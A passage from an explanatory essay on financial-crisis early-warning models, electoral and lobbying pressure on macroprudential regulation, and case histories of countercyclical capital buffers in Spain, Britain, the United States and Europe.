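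The weak point of the calculation is the 30%, which is an assumption. Greenwood and colleagues say that they have no rigorous estimate of how much early action reduces the damage, or of what unnecessary action costs. They take some comfort from national income growing about normally after false alarms, but that mainly shows that a credit boom without a crisis does little harm. Income might have grown more slowly if officials had tightened policy after every alarm, and the cost of false alarms depends on how much more slowly.

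### Machine learning and simpler models

The red zone uses only two numbers for each sector, so a method that handles more indicators and more complicated patterns might do better. Beutel, List and von Schweinitz (2018), in *An evaluation of early warning models for systemic banking crises*, compared four machine-learning methods with the logit model, a much older technique. Their data covered 22 crises in 15 advanced economies between 1970 and 2016 and ten indicators, including credit, house prices, share prices and the current account. Each model estimated the chance that a crisis would begin five to twelve quarters later.

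A logit model multiplies each indicator by a fixed weight, adds up the results and turns the total z into a probability, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Machine-learning methods are less restrictive. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, which each sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. The nearest-neighbour method finds the past quarters that most resemble the present one and checks whether a crisis followed them.

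Beutel and colleagues scored the models by a measure that, when missed crises and false alarms count equally, is

usefulness = 1 − share of pre-crisis quarters missed − share of quiet quarters with a false alarm.

A signal that always warns or never warns scores 0, and a perfect signal scores 1. A signal with the rates in the earlier example would score 0.6. When the models predicted the same data they had learned from, the random forest scored 0.99 with all ten indicators and the nearest-neighbour method 0.96, against 0.51 for the logit model.

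The ranking changed when Beutel and colleagues tested the models' forecasts. For each quarter from the third quarter of 2005 to the end of 2016, they fitted every model only to earlier data. The logit model did better than all four machine-learning methods, which often scored worse than always warning of a crisis or never warning of one. The logit model would have predicted the crisis of 2007–2008 in many countries. A later version of the paper, *Does Machine Learning Help us Predict Banking Crises?*, reached the same conclusion.

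The likely cause is overfitting, which Haldane and Madouros also found in models of bank failure. If the nearest-neighbour method uses only one neighbour, each quarter in its training data is its own closest match, so the method classifies all those quarters correctly. This does not show whether it can recognise a new boom. Only 13 of the 22 crises came before the one in 2007–2008, and a flexible method can easily fit all 13 by chance with some combination of ten indicators.

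Earlier research had been more favourable to machine learning. Holopainen and Sarlin (2017) also tested several methods on data the models had not seen, and concluded that machine learning could improve on the logit model. Beutel and colleagues point out that their data contained relatively few crises, which makes any ranking of the methods fragile.

The testing method can also change the result. In cross-validation, researchers divide the data into parts and predict each part with a model fitted to the others. If one quarter of a boom is in the test data and the next quarter is in the fitting data, the fitting data almost contain the answer. The model may also be fitted to data from 2010 and then used to predict 2006. Beutel and colleagues cite research on forecasting civil wars, which found that cross-validation can greatly exaggerate accuracy when researchers use it both to adjust a model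 and to judge it. Beutel and colleagues used it only to adjust their models, on data from before the test period, and allowed for links between countries and between neighbouring quarters.

Forecasters also learn late whether a period preceded a crisis. In early 2006, nobody could yet label 2004 as a quiet year, because a crisis might still have begun within the following twelve quarters. Beutel and colleagues therefore usually trained their models only on data up to early 2003 for the early 2006 forecast. Cross-validation that ignores this delay uses three years of information that no official would have had.

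The test by Beutel and colleagues favours the logit model because most of the nine crises in the later period belong to one international episode, which followed the familiar pattern of fast credit growth and rising house prices. A simple model with stable weights should do well when the next crisis resembles earlier ones. If the financial system changes, the old weights may produce misleading forecasts, though a flexible method would also have no examples of the new kind of crisis to learn from. The comparison also covers only some of the available methods. It omits neural networks because fitting them repeatedly would have taken too much computing time.

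More data could help machine learning, but adding an indicator often means dropping crises that its data don't cover. Beutel and colleagues wanted to include the share of income that borrowers spend on servicing debt, but using the available series would have removed five of the 13 earlier crises and about 400 of the 1,801 observations. Data from banks' balance sheets covered an even shorter period. Longer historical records would add crises, but from banking systems that differ more from today's.

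### Accuracy measured in hindsight

Researchers who test warning signals usually know when the crises happened, which can make a signal look more accurate than it would have been at the time. Thresholds are one source of the problem, because officials in 1985 could not have known which credit booms would rank in the top fifth of all booms up to 2012. When Greenwood and colleagues recalculated their thresholds each year from past data alone, the signals were weaker but still useful. The chance of a crisis within three years rose by 34 percentage points instead of 38 in the business red zone, and by 24 instead of 30 in the household red zone.

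Recalculating thresholds does not remove the hindsight in the choice of indicators. After 2008 researchers knew to watch mortgages and house prices, and a test that includes 2008 will favor those indicators. Greenwood and colleagues reply that economists attributed crises to credit booms long before 2008. Hyman Minsky and Charles Kindleberger had done so by the 1970s, and Borio and Philip Lowe showed in 2002 that fast growth in credit and asset prices preceded banking crises. The household signal was also stronger in data that ended in 2000 than in the full sample. This is good evidence that the relationship could have been found before the crisis, but officials in 2000 would still have had to choose it from many competing explanations.

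Testing many indicators also produces some false findings by chance. If eleven useless and unrelated indicators each have a 5% chance of passing a statistical test, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43%. *Bubbles for Fama* examines eleven features of price run-ups, so Greenwood and colleagues applied a correction designed to keep false findings to about a tenth of all findings. Six of the features still distinguished American run-ups that ended in a crash from those that did not. The correction can account only for features the researchers report trying, not for any that earlier writers tried and dropped.

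Long booms can exaggerate the evidence in another way. A country that stays in the red zone for three years before one crisis supplies three correct warnings, but they are hardly independent. In one test in *Predictable Financial Crises*, the t-statistic, which measures how clearly a result stands out from chance, is 5.6 when every country-year is treated as independent. It falls to 3.1 when the test allows for links over time and between countries. The relationship is still unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the number of observations suggests.

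The choice of crises also affects the score. Beutel and colleagues excluded crises with purely foreign causes because their models used mainly domestic data and could not be expected to predict them. This is reasonable for comparing methods, but officials cannot exclude such crises in advance, and banks need capital whatever the cause. A signal's record on domestic crises therefore overstates the protection it would give.

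Historians disagree on when crises began. The list used in *Predictable Financial Crises* dates Britain's most recent crisis from 2008, while one by Jordà, Schularick and Taylor dates it from 2007. If a crisis must follow within three years of a warning, a warning in 2004 would be correct using the 2007 date and a false alarm using the 2008 date. Reinhart and Rogoff's list includes British crises in 1984 and 1995 that the other two omit. The main results in *Predictable Financial Crises* broadly hold with all three lists.

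The choice of crisis list still matters for deciding when to act. In the country-years that all three lists cover, the yearly risk of a crisis is 3.5% on Baron, Verner and Xiong's list and 2.8% on Jordà, Schularick and Taylor's. Acting on a signal that catches 80% of crises and raises false alarms in 20% of quiet years is worthwhile only if the loss avoided is at least about seven times the cost of a false alarm using the first list, or almost nine times using the second. The difference would rarely change the decision about a small capital buffer, but it could determine whether a costly measure is worth taking.

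## Statistics on elections, lobbying and who holds the power to decide

A timely warning is useless if officials will not act on it. The theory of inaction bias predicts that they will delay unpopular measures, and researchers can test this around elections because the dates are usually known well ahead. Between 2000 and 2014, authorities in 58 countries were less likely to tighten rules on mortgages and consumer loans just before an election. But the pattern does not appear in newer data, and it depends on so few decisions that it may have been due to chance. Separate evidence that lenders influence politicians comes mostly from the American mortgage boom. Countries that give a financial stability committee real powers use the countercyclical buffer more, though the committee may not be the reason.

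### Fewer tightenings before elections

Müller (2023), in *Electoral Cycles in Macroprudential Regulation*, examined quarterly changes in regulation around 221 elections. A working paper with the same title, Müller (2019), details the method and estimates. His main measure is an index, from −3 to 3, of changes in sectoral capital requirements, mostly on mortgages and consumer loans. Many of these changes alter the risk weight on mortgages. For example, if the weight on a $200,000 mortgage rises from 35% to 50%, a bank with a 10% capital requirement needs $10,000 of capital for the loan instead of $7,000.

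Müller estimated the equation

ΔRᵢₜ = αᵢ + μₜ + βPreᵢₜ + γ′Xᵢₜ + ψΔRᵢₜ₋₁ + εᵢₜ,

where ΔRᵢₜ is the change in the index in country i and quarter t, and Preᵢₜ is 1 in the quarter before an election and 0 otherwise. The number of interest is β, the average difference that a coming election makes. The term αᵢ removes each country's own average, so that a country which tightens often does not distort the result. The term μₜ removes whatever happened everywhere in the same quarter, such as the panic of late 2008. X contains 18 measures of the economy and the banks, ψ allows for the previous quarter's decision, and ε is whatever remains unexplained.

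A stricter version compares only quarters of the same year in the same country. For a country that votes in October 2006, this means comparing the third quarter of 2006, just before the vote, with the other three. The difference therefore cannot come from anything that changes only from year to year, such as the party in power or the general state of the banks.

| Comparison | Estimated effect of a coming election on the index |
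|---|---|
| No economic controls | −0.020 |
| With economic and banking controls | −0.029 |
| Within the same country and year | −0.041 |
| Elections on the regular schedule | −0.035 |
| Elections off the schedule | −0.014 (not significant) |
| Close elections | −0.053 |
| Elections with a clear winner | −0.005 (not significant) |

The average change over all quarters was 0.011, a slight tightening, so even the smallest of the first three estimates more than offsets it. Müller writes that elections explain 11% of the variation in these decisions, or over 20% in the strictest comparison, but he gets these figures by dividing the effect by the index's standard deviation, 0.182. They therefore measure the size of the effect in a quarter before an election. Only about one quarter in sixteen came just before an election, so elections explain well under 1% of the variance over all quarters.

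The effect came from a lack of tightening. Müller counted 51 changes in sectoral capital requirements, apparently all tightenings, and none fell in the quarter before an election. Authorities were also less likely to tighten loan-to-value limits two quarters before a vote, but this evidence is weaker because he measured it at the point where the effect seemed largest. He found little sign of an election cycle in general capital requirements or reserve requirements, which apply to all lending. The countercyclical buffer is also a general requirement, so his results give less reason to expect elections to delay it than to delay a limit on mortgages.

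Most worryingly, the effect was more than twice as large where private credit was growing much faster than usual relative to national income (one standard deviation above the average), and regulation there was already looser three quarters before the vote. Authorities did not clearly catch up afterwards. If they had, an election would have delayed tightening by only a few months, which is short compared with the year's notice that banks receive of a higher buffer. Müller suggests that elections may leave regulation permanently looser, but the post-election estimates are too imprecise to settle the question.

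He considered several innocent explanations. The economy and the banks did not look systematically different before elections, and the effect was no larger when uncertainty about economic policy was high. He also invented 1,000 sets of election dates, and fewer than 1% of them produced as strong a result as the real ones.

Inertia, the possibility that governments do less of everything while they campaign, is harder to rule out. Müller replies that inertia would make loosening rarer too, and that he found a decline only in tightening. However, an average change of 0.011 over roughly 3,500 country-quarters comes to a net tightening of about 38 steps. If authorities tightened 51 times, one step at a time, they loosened only about 13 times. Fewer than one of those loosenings would be expected just before an election by chance, so a decline would have been almost impossible to see.

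### The pattern disappears in newer data

In *Electoral Cycles in Macroprudential Regulation*, a replication for the Institute for Replication, Gáspár, Sandström and colleagues (2025) fully reproduced Müller's results. They then measured the changes in regulation differently, recalculated the margins of error by repeatedly resampling the data, and altered the main equations. The results held under all these changes but disappeared in new data covering a longer period. The replicators also found suggestive evidence that the original results depended on rather little variation in what authorities did.

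The 51 changes show how little. With 221 elections in 58 countries over 60 quarters, about 6.4% of all quarters came just before a vote, so chance would put about three of the 51 changes there. None fell there. If each was equally likely to come in any quarter, the probability of that is

(1 − 0.0635)⁵¹ ≈ 3.5%.

If just one of these decisions had come shortly before an election, the probability of so few would have been about 16%, and few economists would have called the result significant. This calculation is cruder than Müller's test with invented dates because it ignores differences between countries and periods. But his test and the replication's robustness tests rely on the same handful of missing decisions. Changing the method can show whether the result depends on the method, but not whether the same thing would happen in other years.

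The replication's last result deserves as much weight as the original finding because it uses newer data. The reasons the pattern vanished are a matter of conjecture. The simplest possibility is that it arose by chance. It may also have been real but ended, perhaps because governments gave authorities clearer duties after the financial crisis, or because politicians who remembered the crisis interfered less. Many later changes also implemented international agreements, whose timetables were set without regard to national elections.

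Combining the data could easily hide a pattern that existed only in the early years. Suppose the later years added another 51 tightenings, three of them just before elections, about the number expected by chance. The whole period would then have three pre-election tightenings when six or seven would be expected, and the probability of so few would be about 11%. One could not tell from such a result whether the pattern had ended or had never existed.

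The databases may also disagree about what happened, because researchers have to judge whether each rule change counts as a tightening and often judge differently. When Müller compared two databases' records of housing tax changes, the correlation was only 0.06. It ranged from about 0.33 to 0.80 for the categories with the best agreement, such as loan-to-value limits and risk weights. He did find an electoral cycle in two other databases, which makes it less likely that his result came from one team's coding. The most informative check would be to apply the newer data to 2000–2014 alone. If the pattern disappeared in those years as well, differences in coding would be the likely cause. If it remained, either something changed after 2014 or the early pattern was luck.

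Sever and Yücel (2022), in *The effects of elections on macroprudential policy*, used a larger sample of 80 countries from 1990 to 2016 and found a different electoral cycle. Authorities were more likely to actively loosen policy in the year before an election, especially in countries with weak institutions, and did not reverse the loosening in the year after. The effect was stronger in countries that were less financially open, had used macroprudential policy less in the past and had lower inflation. Müller had also reported more loosening before close elections when he counted every type of tool, in a summary of an early version of his work that covered 217 elections.

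These results make pure chance a somewhat less likely explanation, since Sever and Yücel's data begin ten years earlier. But the two samples share the years 2000 to 2014, and neither extends far beyond 2014. The studies also differ on whether officials loosen the rules or merely fail to tighten them, which matters for designing a remedy. A "comply or explain" rule for the buffer would help against a failure to tighten but would do nothing to stop a government determined to relax the rules.

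### Voters or banks

Politicians may oppose tighter credit because voters want mortgages or because banks want to lend. Moving decisions away from election dates might reduce the pressure from voters but not from banks, which lobby all the time.

Müller's results suggest that the cycle is related to voters, since it was strongest in the tools that affect ordinary borrowers most directly. It was also stronger where political institutions were weak, the state owned more businesses, the opposition was divided, or the head of the central bank had once worked at the finance ministry. It seemed to be absent where bank supervisors were politically independent, but that estimate was not statistically significant.

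He then looked for signs of capture. If banks caused the cycle, it should have been stronger where a few banks dominated the market, where more banks had former politicians on their boards, or where the head of the central bank had worked in finance. None of these made a clear difference, and neither did a country's rules on political donations or the share of all its companies with political connections. Müller advises caution because the measures are indirect.

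His design has a more basic limit, because it can detect only influence that rises and falls with elections. If banks in one country consistently blocked two of every three attempts to tighten, that country would tighten less than others in every quarter, but αᵢ removes such lasting differences between countries. The study could therefore miss even severe capture.

Historical case studies can look for lasting influence, though less rigorously. In *Regulatory Cycles: Revisiting the Political Economy of Financial Crises*, Dagher (2017) reviewed ten famous booms and busts since the eighteenth century and found that governments had usually eased regulation or supervision during the boom. This makes the fear of political pressure more plausible, but Dagher chose episodes that ended badly, and governments may ease regulation just as often in booms that end quietly. The sample therefore can't show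 how often a crisis followed easing, which we would need to know to judge how dangerous easing is.

Easing before a crisis does not prove that banks asked for it. *Regulatory Cycles* (Almasi, Dagher and Prato, 2022) presents a model in which politicians' wish to win elections is enough to loosen regulation in booms. In the model, voters are polarised and only some politicians are competent. The competent ones take risks with regulation to set themselves apart, although everyone would be better off if they held back.

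Igan, Mishra and Tressel (2011), in *A Fistful of Dollars*, matched financial firms' lobbying records with their lending during the American mortgage boom, from 2000 to 2007. Lenders that lobbied more on mortgage issues made larger loans relative to borrowers' incomes, expanded their lending faster and sold a faster-growing share of their loans to investors. In 2008, more borrowers fell behind on their payments in areas where these lenders had grown fastest.

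One explanation is that lobbying kept the rules loose enough for these firms to take more risk. Another is that firms already planning to lend riskily lobbied more because they had the most to lose from tighter rules. Igan, Mishra and Tressel tried to separate the two, for instance by checking whether lobbying on unrelated subjects was associated with the same risky lending. It was not. This rules out the idea that large or aggressive firms simply lobby on everything, but it is consistent with both explanations of mortgage lobbying.

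*The Political Economy of the Subprime Mortgage Credit Expansion* (Mian, Sufi and Trebbi, 2013) found that from 2002 the mortgage industry directed more of its campaign contributions to US representatives whose districts had many subprime borrowers, people with poor credit records. As the boom went on, both the contributions and the number of such borrowers increasingly predicted how a representative voted on housing laws. Lenders and subprime borrowers both wanted easier credit, and their influence was often present in the same districts, so it is difficult to separate the effect of each on votes.

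Both American studies concern lenders and legislators before the United States had a countercyclical buffer. They show that the mortgage industry tried to influence policy during a boom and may well have succeeded. A supervisor with a legal duty to protect the financial system may be harder to persuade than a member of Congress who needs campaign money.

### Independent central banks and powerful committees

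Governments that worry about political pressure often give macroprudential powers to the central bank, reasoning that its independence already protects interest rates from such pressure. Müller found that interest rates tended to be lower before elections in countries with less independent central banks, and that independence removed this pattern. But independence made little difference to the electoral cycle in macroprudential policy, even where the central bank made the decisions. On his most favourable estimate, a central bank would have to be almost three standard deviations more independent than average to cancel that cycle.

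Independence may achieve less here because governments can undo some of the effects of targeted tools. Suppose the central bank lowers the loan-to-value limit from 90% to 80%, so that the buyer of a $300,000 house needs a deposit of $60,000 instead of $30,000. If the government then abolishes a 3% tax on house purchases, the buyer saves $9,000, or 30% of the extra deposit. Before the 2007 election, at the height of Ireland's housing boom, the Irish government promised to cut this kind of tax for first-time buyers.

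The result on central banks is less secure than the main finding. Müller repeats in the abstract of the published article that the cycle is stronger in economic expansions, before uncertain elections, and where regulators have close ties to politicians, but omits the claim about central banks that was prominent in the working paper's abstract. Neither abstract mentions the tests for capture. The results on central banks and capture are therefore best treated as findings of the working paper. Both also explain variations in a cycle that no longer appears in newer data, so the doubts about the cycle apply to them too.

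The same is true of a more hopeful result about financial stability committees, which usually bring together the central bank, other regulators and often the finance ministry. About half of the countries in the working paper had one. Committees that could only give advice made no difference to the electoral cycle. Those that could carry out policy themselves had an estimated effect of 0.039 towards tightening, enough to offset the cycle completely.

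In *Financial Stability Committees and Basel III Macroprudential Capital Buffers*, Edge and Liang (2020) examined which countries had used the countercyclical buffer. Countries were more likely to have used it if they had a financial stability committee with stronger powers and fewer member agencies, and more likely still if the committee or the finance ministry set the buffer directly. In countries with these stronger, smaller committees, use of the buffer also depended more on how fast credit was growing, which suggests that they were responding to risk.

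The result on the number of agencies fits Agur and Sharma's concern about shared decisions. The result on finance ministries is more surprising, because giving a minister the decision seems to invite the interference that critics fear. There are two possible explanations, both speculative. A government that has taken part in a decision may be less likely to undo it with taxes or subsidies, and a minister may be more willing than an unelected official to accept the blame for an unpopular measure.

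Comparisons between countries cannot show that a strong committee causes a country to use the buffer, because governments choose their committees. In a hypothetical group of 60 countries, 20 governments worry a great deal about financial crises and 40 do not. Of the worried governments, 15 set up a strong committee, as do 10 of the others. With or without a strong committee, 60% of the worried governments and 10% of the others use the buffer. The buffer is then in use in 10 of the 25 countries with strong committees (40%), but in only 6 of the 35 without (17%). The committees appear to more than double the buffer's use, although they have no effect on it.

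Researchers can allow for differences that they can measure, such as income or the size of the banking system, but a government's concern about crises is hard to measure. Following the same countries before and after they gave a committee real powers would be more convincing, but this is difficult so far because the buffer dates only from 2010 and many countries set up their committees at about the same time. The statistics also don't measure how well a committee uses the buffer. A committee that raises it whenever credit grows fast will look responsive, even if it acts too late or responds to a boom that would have ended harmlessly.

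## Case histories of buffers and rules in use

Whether a country used its buffer in time depends on when officials voted, when banks had to comply and when the losses came, which a count of countries using buffers does not show. Spain had a rule that built up reserves automatically from 2000, eight years before the country needed them, but the reserves were too small. British officials announced six increases in their buffer between 2016 and 2022 and cancelled two before they took effect. The United States has kept its buffer rate at zero throughout. The pandemic of March 2020 was easy to recognise, but authorities could release only the capital they had already made banks build up. Many authorities have since adopted buffers that apply in ordinary times, which depend less on spotting a boom but make banks hold extra capital in years when nothing goes wrong.

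### Spain's automatic reserves

Banks set aside provisions out of their profits to cover bad loans. They normally do this when borrowers get into trouble, so provisions are lowest in a boom. In July 2000 the Bank of Spain, the country's central bank and bank supervisor, began to require extra "dynamic" provisions in good years for use in bad ones. In the version that applied from 2005, a bank's yearly addition to this fund was

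αΔC + βC − S,

where C is the bank's stock of loans, ΔC is the year's growth in loans, and S is the year's ordinary provisions against loans that have gone bad. The first term covers losses that are probably hidden in new lending. The rest compares ordinary provisions in an average year, βC, with this year's. When few loans go bad, S is below βC and the fund grows. When many do, the formula turns negative and the bank draws on the fund. The Bank of Spain sorted loans into six risk classes with different values of α and β, which it based on losses in the previous credit cycle.

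For medium-risk loans α was 1.8% and β was 0.65%. Suppose a bank's stock of these loans grows from €100 billion to €120 billion in a boom year, and ordinary provisions are €0.24 billion. The bank adds 0.36 + 0.78 − 0.24 = €0.9 billion to the fund. If lending then stops growing and ordinary provisions jump to 3% of loans, or €3.6 billion, the formula gives 0.78 − 3.6 = −€2.82 billion. Nobody has to decide whether there is a boom, agree on a response or announce a release, so the rule removes most of the delays that affect a buffer set by committee.

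The rule also capped the fund at 125% of αC, which is €2.7 billion for this bank. Three boom years would fill the fund, and one bad year would empty it. Without the cap, seven boom years at the same pace would have built up €6.3 billion, enough to cover a little over two bad years.

By the end of 2007 Spanish banks' provisions equalled about 1.3% of their total assets. Bad loans then rose from under 1% of lending in 2007 to more than 13% in 2013. If banks recovered half the value of those loans, they lost over 6% of their lending, several times what they had set aside. Spain borrowed about €41 billion from its European partners to recapitalise its banks. The provisions had also done little to restrain the boom, since credit was growing by more than 20% a year in the mid-2000s.

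Jiménez, Ongena, Peydró and Saurina (2017), in *Macroprudential Policy, Countercyclical Bank Capital Buffers, and Credit Supply*, used records of individual loans to study the scheme. They found that banks that entered the crisis with larger reserves then lent more to the same firms than other banks did. The reserves were therefore built up in time to help, though they were far too small to prevent a banking crisis. The rule's designers needed to know roughly how bad the bust would be, though not when it would come, and the previous cycle was a poor guide to its severity.

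Spain's rule still depended on officials' decisions. The 2005 revision came in the middle of the boom, when lending was growing fastest, and Jiménez and colleagues describe it as a net loosening for most banks. International accounting standards were part of the reason, because they allowed provisions only for losses that had already occurred. In late 2008 the Bank of Spain changed the rule again, lowering the fund's required minimum from 33% to 10% of αC. This made another €0.5 billion available to the bank in the example. The second change was sensible, since reserves that a bank may not use do not absorb losses. But a formula that officials can rewrite during a boom offers only partial protection against inaction bias.

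### Britain's six increases

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee sets the British countercyclical buffer. It made the following decisions between 2016 and 2022.

| Date of decision | New rate | Date in force |
|---|---|---|
| 29 March 2016 | 0.5% | Due 29 March 2017, cancelled |
| 5 July 2016 | 0% | At once |
| 27 June 2017 | 0.5% | 27 June 2018 |
| 28 November 2017 | 1% | 28 November 2018 |
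| 16 December 2019 | 2% | Due 16 December 2020, cancelled |
| 11 March 2020 | 0% | At once |
| 13 December 2021 | 1% | 13 December 2022 |
| 5 July 2022 | 2% | 5 July 2023 |

The Committee cancelled the first increase 14 weeks after announcing it. Britain had voted in June 2016 to leave the European Union, and the Committee feared that banks would respond to the uncertainty by lending less. The increase was not due to take effect for another nine months, but cancelling it still helped banks that had started to prepare. The Committee put the reduction in required capital at £5.7 billion and said that this could support up to £150 billion of lending, though that figure measures capacity to lend rather than actual lending.

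The severe downturn did not come, so in hindsight the release was unnecessary. A year later the Committee announced the same 0.5% again. The release delayed the buffer by fifteen months, from March 2017 to June 2018, but did little harm because no crisis occurred in that time. It still shows that officials can misjudge a release as well as an increase, and that an increase they cancel in a day takes another year to restore.

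By March 2020 the rate was 1%. The Committee had voted in December 2019 to double it because it had changed its mind about how large the buffer should be in ordinary times, not because it saw a boom. The increase was still nine months from taking effect when the pandemic struck. If the Committee had reached the same view a year earlier, it would have had twice as much to release.

Britain would have had no buffer to release if it had followed the Basel formula. Its credit-to-GDP gap was well below zero throughout these years, so the formula gave a rate of 0%. The gap was negative because lending had grown slowly since the financial crisis, while the estimated trend still reflected the boom before it. Officials' judgement clearly did better than the rule here, although they were no better at predicting the shock. They had decided that banks should have some capital to release whatever the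 state of the cycle.

Rebuilding the buffer took much longer. When the Committee cut the rate in March 2020, it told banks that no increase would take effect for at least two years, the kind of promise the Basel Committee recommends. As a result, the rate stayed at zero for 33 months and took 40 months to reach 2%. British banks faced a positive rate for only about 27 of the 87 months between the first decision and July 2023.

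### The American zero

The Federal Reserve can set a buffer of up to 2.5% for the largest American banks, but it has kept the rate at zero since adopting its framework in 2016. It said then that it would raise the rate when threats to the financial system were meaningfully above normal, and it has since maintained that they were not. Officials have also argued that large American banks already face high requirements in all conditions, and that the annual stress tests make those requirements sensitive to risk. If so, American banks with a rate of zero may hold at least as much capital as banks in a country with a rate of 1%.

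These reasons came closest to being tested on 6 March 2019, when the Board of Governors voted four to one to keep the buffer rate at zero. Lael Brainard, who dissented, thought that banks should build up more capital while high profits meant they could easily afford it. If the majority had agreed with her and given the usual year's notice, the increase would have taken full effect in March 2020, as the pandemic took hold. Instead, the Federal Reserve encouraged banks to use their other buffers and temporarily excluded government bonds and central bank deposits from the calculation of their leverage ratios.

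The vote cannot show who was right. Neither side expected a pandemic, so the majority may have read the financial system correctly and still been left with nothing to release. The Federal Reserve's unbroken run of zeros also has two possible explanations. Officials may have judged each year that risk was ordinary, or they may have found that zero was always the easiest choice. A published statement of which readings would lead to an increase would help to distinguish the two. The phrase "meaningfully above normal" does not specify those readings, because it depends on what officials consider normal.

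### A shock that everyone could see

In March 2020 authorities recognised the shock within days. Governments had closed shops, schools and factories, so it was clear without credit statistics that many firms would soon be short of cash. Several authorities cut their buffers within a week of the British decision, and banks could use the capital immediately. Cutting the buffers was also politically easy, because it relieved banks and borrowers at once and the drawback was a weaker defence against some later shock.

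How much relief an authority could offer depended on votes taken at least a year before. Sweden had reached a rate of 2.5% in September 2019 and cut it to zero. Germany had announced a rate of 0.25% for July 2020 and could only cancel it. Most European authorities were closer to Germany's position than to Sweden's. *Using the countercyclical capital buffer to build resilience early in the cycle* (2025), a joint report by the European Central Bank (ECB) and the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), puts the average countercyclical buffer in the European Union at 0.3% of risk-weighted assets at the end of 2019. All buffers together came to 4.0%. For a bank with risk-weighted assets of €500 billion, 0.3% is €1.5 billion.

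At the start of the pandemic, euro area authorities freed about €140 billion of bank capital by relaxing various requirements. Only €20 billion of this came from macroprudential buffers, including €12 billion from the countercyclical buffer. Although the countercyclical buffer was designed for a sudden need to release capital, it provided less than a tenth of the €140 billion.

The low rates show a flaw in the policy's design more than a failure by officials to recognise a boom. The original scheme assumed that the danger would follow a credit boom, so a country without one had no reason to prepare. The pandemic did not grow out of excessive lending, and an authority that had measured the credit cycle perfectly might still have set its buffer at zero in 2019.

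The other €120 billion also weakens the claim that an authority without a buffer is helpless, because supervisors found other requirements to relax. The ECB/ESRB report responds that banks may be more willing to use capital that an authority has explicitly released. A bank that dips into a buffer still in force can face limits on its dividends, whereas using released capital does not break any requirement. The experience of 2020 does not settle how much this matters, because governments guaranteed loans and supported incomes on a huge scale, banks lost far less than they feared, and few came close to their limits.

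### Buffers for ordinary times

Positive neutral rates apply even when risk is neither subdued nor elevated, and are meant to ensure that authorities have a buffer to release. Authorities can still raise the buffer in a boom. Britain was the first country to adopt this approach, in 2016. By January 2025, seventeen countries in the European Economic Area (the European Union with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) had adopted it, as had Hong Kong and Australia. Most of the seventeen have a stated target between 0.5% and 2%, while a few raise the buffer early and gradually without a stated target. Calibrations by ECB economists suggest a rate of 1 to 1.5% for the euro area.

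The ECB/ESRB report is based on a survey of the authorities that belong to the European Systemic Risk Board. One of the main reasons they gave for the change was that they recognise risks late and with much uncertainty, much as their critics had been saying. They also wanted to spread the build-up over more years, which is cheaper for banks, and to have capital ready for shocks unrelated to credit. Most would like European Union law to give the credit-to-GDP gap less prominence in setting the rate, and so have come to share some of the doubts about the gap that Edge and Meisenzahl raised in 2011.

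Most of these authorities do not expect the buffer to be higher at the peak of a boom than under the old approach. The new approach changes what happens before the peak. Suppose an authority wants a 2.5% buffer in a boom but is slow to recognise the boom, so the full buffer applies only from month 27. A second authority is equally slow but has a neutral rate of 1.5%.

| When the shock comes | Buffer available, no neutral rate | Buffer available, neutral rate of 1.5% |
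|---|---|---|
| In a quiet year | 0% | 1.5% |
| In month 20 of a boom | 0% | 1.5% |
| In month 30 of a boom | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| In a boom that officials never recognise | 0% | 1.5% |

The neutral rate reduces the harm if the second authority recognizes the boom late or misses it, though it does not help the authority see the boom sooner. In either case, banks are one percentage point short of the desired buffer instead of two and a half. A false alarm also does less harm, because officials can mistakenly add only one more point.

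Officials still have to choose when to introduce the neutral rate, and the authorities in the survey thought it important to do so when banks and the economy are in good condition. That is easier to judge than whether there is a bubble, because banks publish their profits and capital every quarter. But conditions are rarely ideal, so a reluctant authority has a respectable reason to wait. Officials also need some view of where the cycle stands to call a rate "neutral". The credit gap would be a poor guide to that, because later data often reverse its sign.

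The rate also offers no protection soon after a crisis, when authorities have just released it. Most of the crises that came without warning in Greenwood and colleagues' data happened soon after an earlier one. A country that rebuilt its buffer as slowly as Britain did would probably have little or nothing to release in such a crisis.

### What the ordinary years cost

A neutral rate requires banks to hold extra capital in quiet years. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis cited estimates that put the cost of a 1.5% rate at 0.15 to 0.3% of national income a year. If the yearly risk of a crisis is 4% and a crisis costs 150% of a year's income, the expected loss is 6% of income a year. The neutral rate then covers its cost if it reduces that loss by at least 2.5% on the low cost estimate, or 5% on the high one.

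This threshold is fairly low, but it rises as officials get better at timing. If they would have built the full buffer in time for half of all crises, the neutral rate helps only in the other half, and it must reduce the damage in those by 5 to 10% to be worthwhile. An authority with perfect timing would gain nothing from a neutral rate in a credit crisis, though it would still want some protection against a pandemic or a war. The case for the neutral rate is therefore strongest if officials know as little as the critics say.

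Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much 1.5 points of releasable capital would reduce the damage. The cost estimates are also uncertain. They may be too high for a buffer that authorities phase in while banks are making good profits, because a bank can then often meet a small increase out of earnings it would otherwise have paid to shareholders.

Authorities can avoid most of the standing cost by lowering another requirement when they introduce the neutral rate. In December 2019, the Bank of England planned to offset the move from 1% to 2% with lower requirements for individual banks. Suppose a bank has a 12% capital requirement, none of which the authority can release. If the authority turns one percentage point of this into a countercyclical buffer, the bank still needs 12% in quiet years, but the requirement can fall to 11% in a crisis. The bank enters the crisis no better protected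 against losses than before, and the only gain is that it has less reason to cut lending.

Most European authorities in the ECB/ESRB survey saw no need for such an offset, except to avoid requiring banks to hold capital twice for the same risk. They have therefore accepted the standing cost in return for more capital. Such a neutral rate resembles the permanently higher capital that some critics of countercyclical policy prefer, but officials can lower it. This makes it more useful in a crisis, if officials recognise the right moment and banks believe the release will last.

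Several authorities that have not adopted a neutral rate argue that they already have a tool for unexpected shocks, the systemic risk buffer. This is a separate European requirement that national authorities can also release, and Italy has chosen to rely on it. The objection is about which law to use and has little bearing on timing, because a systemic risk buffer must also be in place before the shock.

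### Waiting in 2026

The notice period has not shortened. The Czech National Bank announced a buffer increase in June 2026 that takes effect in July 2027. According to EconoTimes' *ECB’s Vujčić Warns as AI Valuations and Fiscal Imbalances Cloud Outlook* (2026), Lithuania will raise its buffer from 1% to 1.25% in August 2027, and Croatia will raise its buffer from 2% to 2.25% in October 2027. If a shock arrives before these increases take effect, the authorities can release only the buffers already in force, as happened in Britain in 2020.

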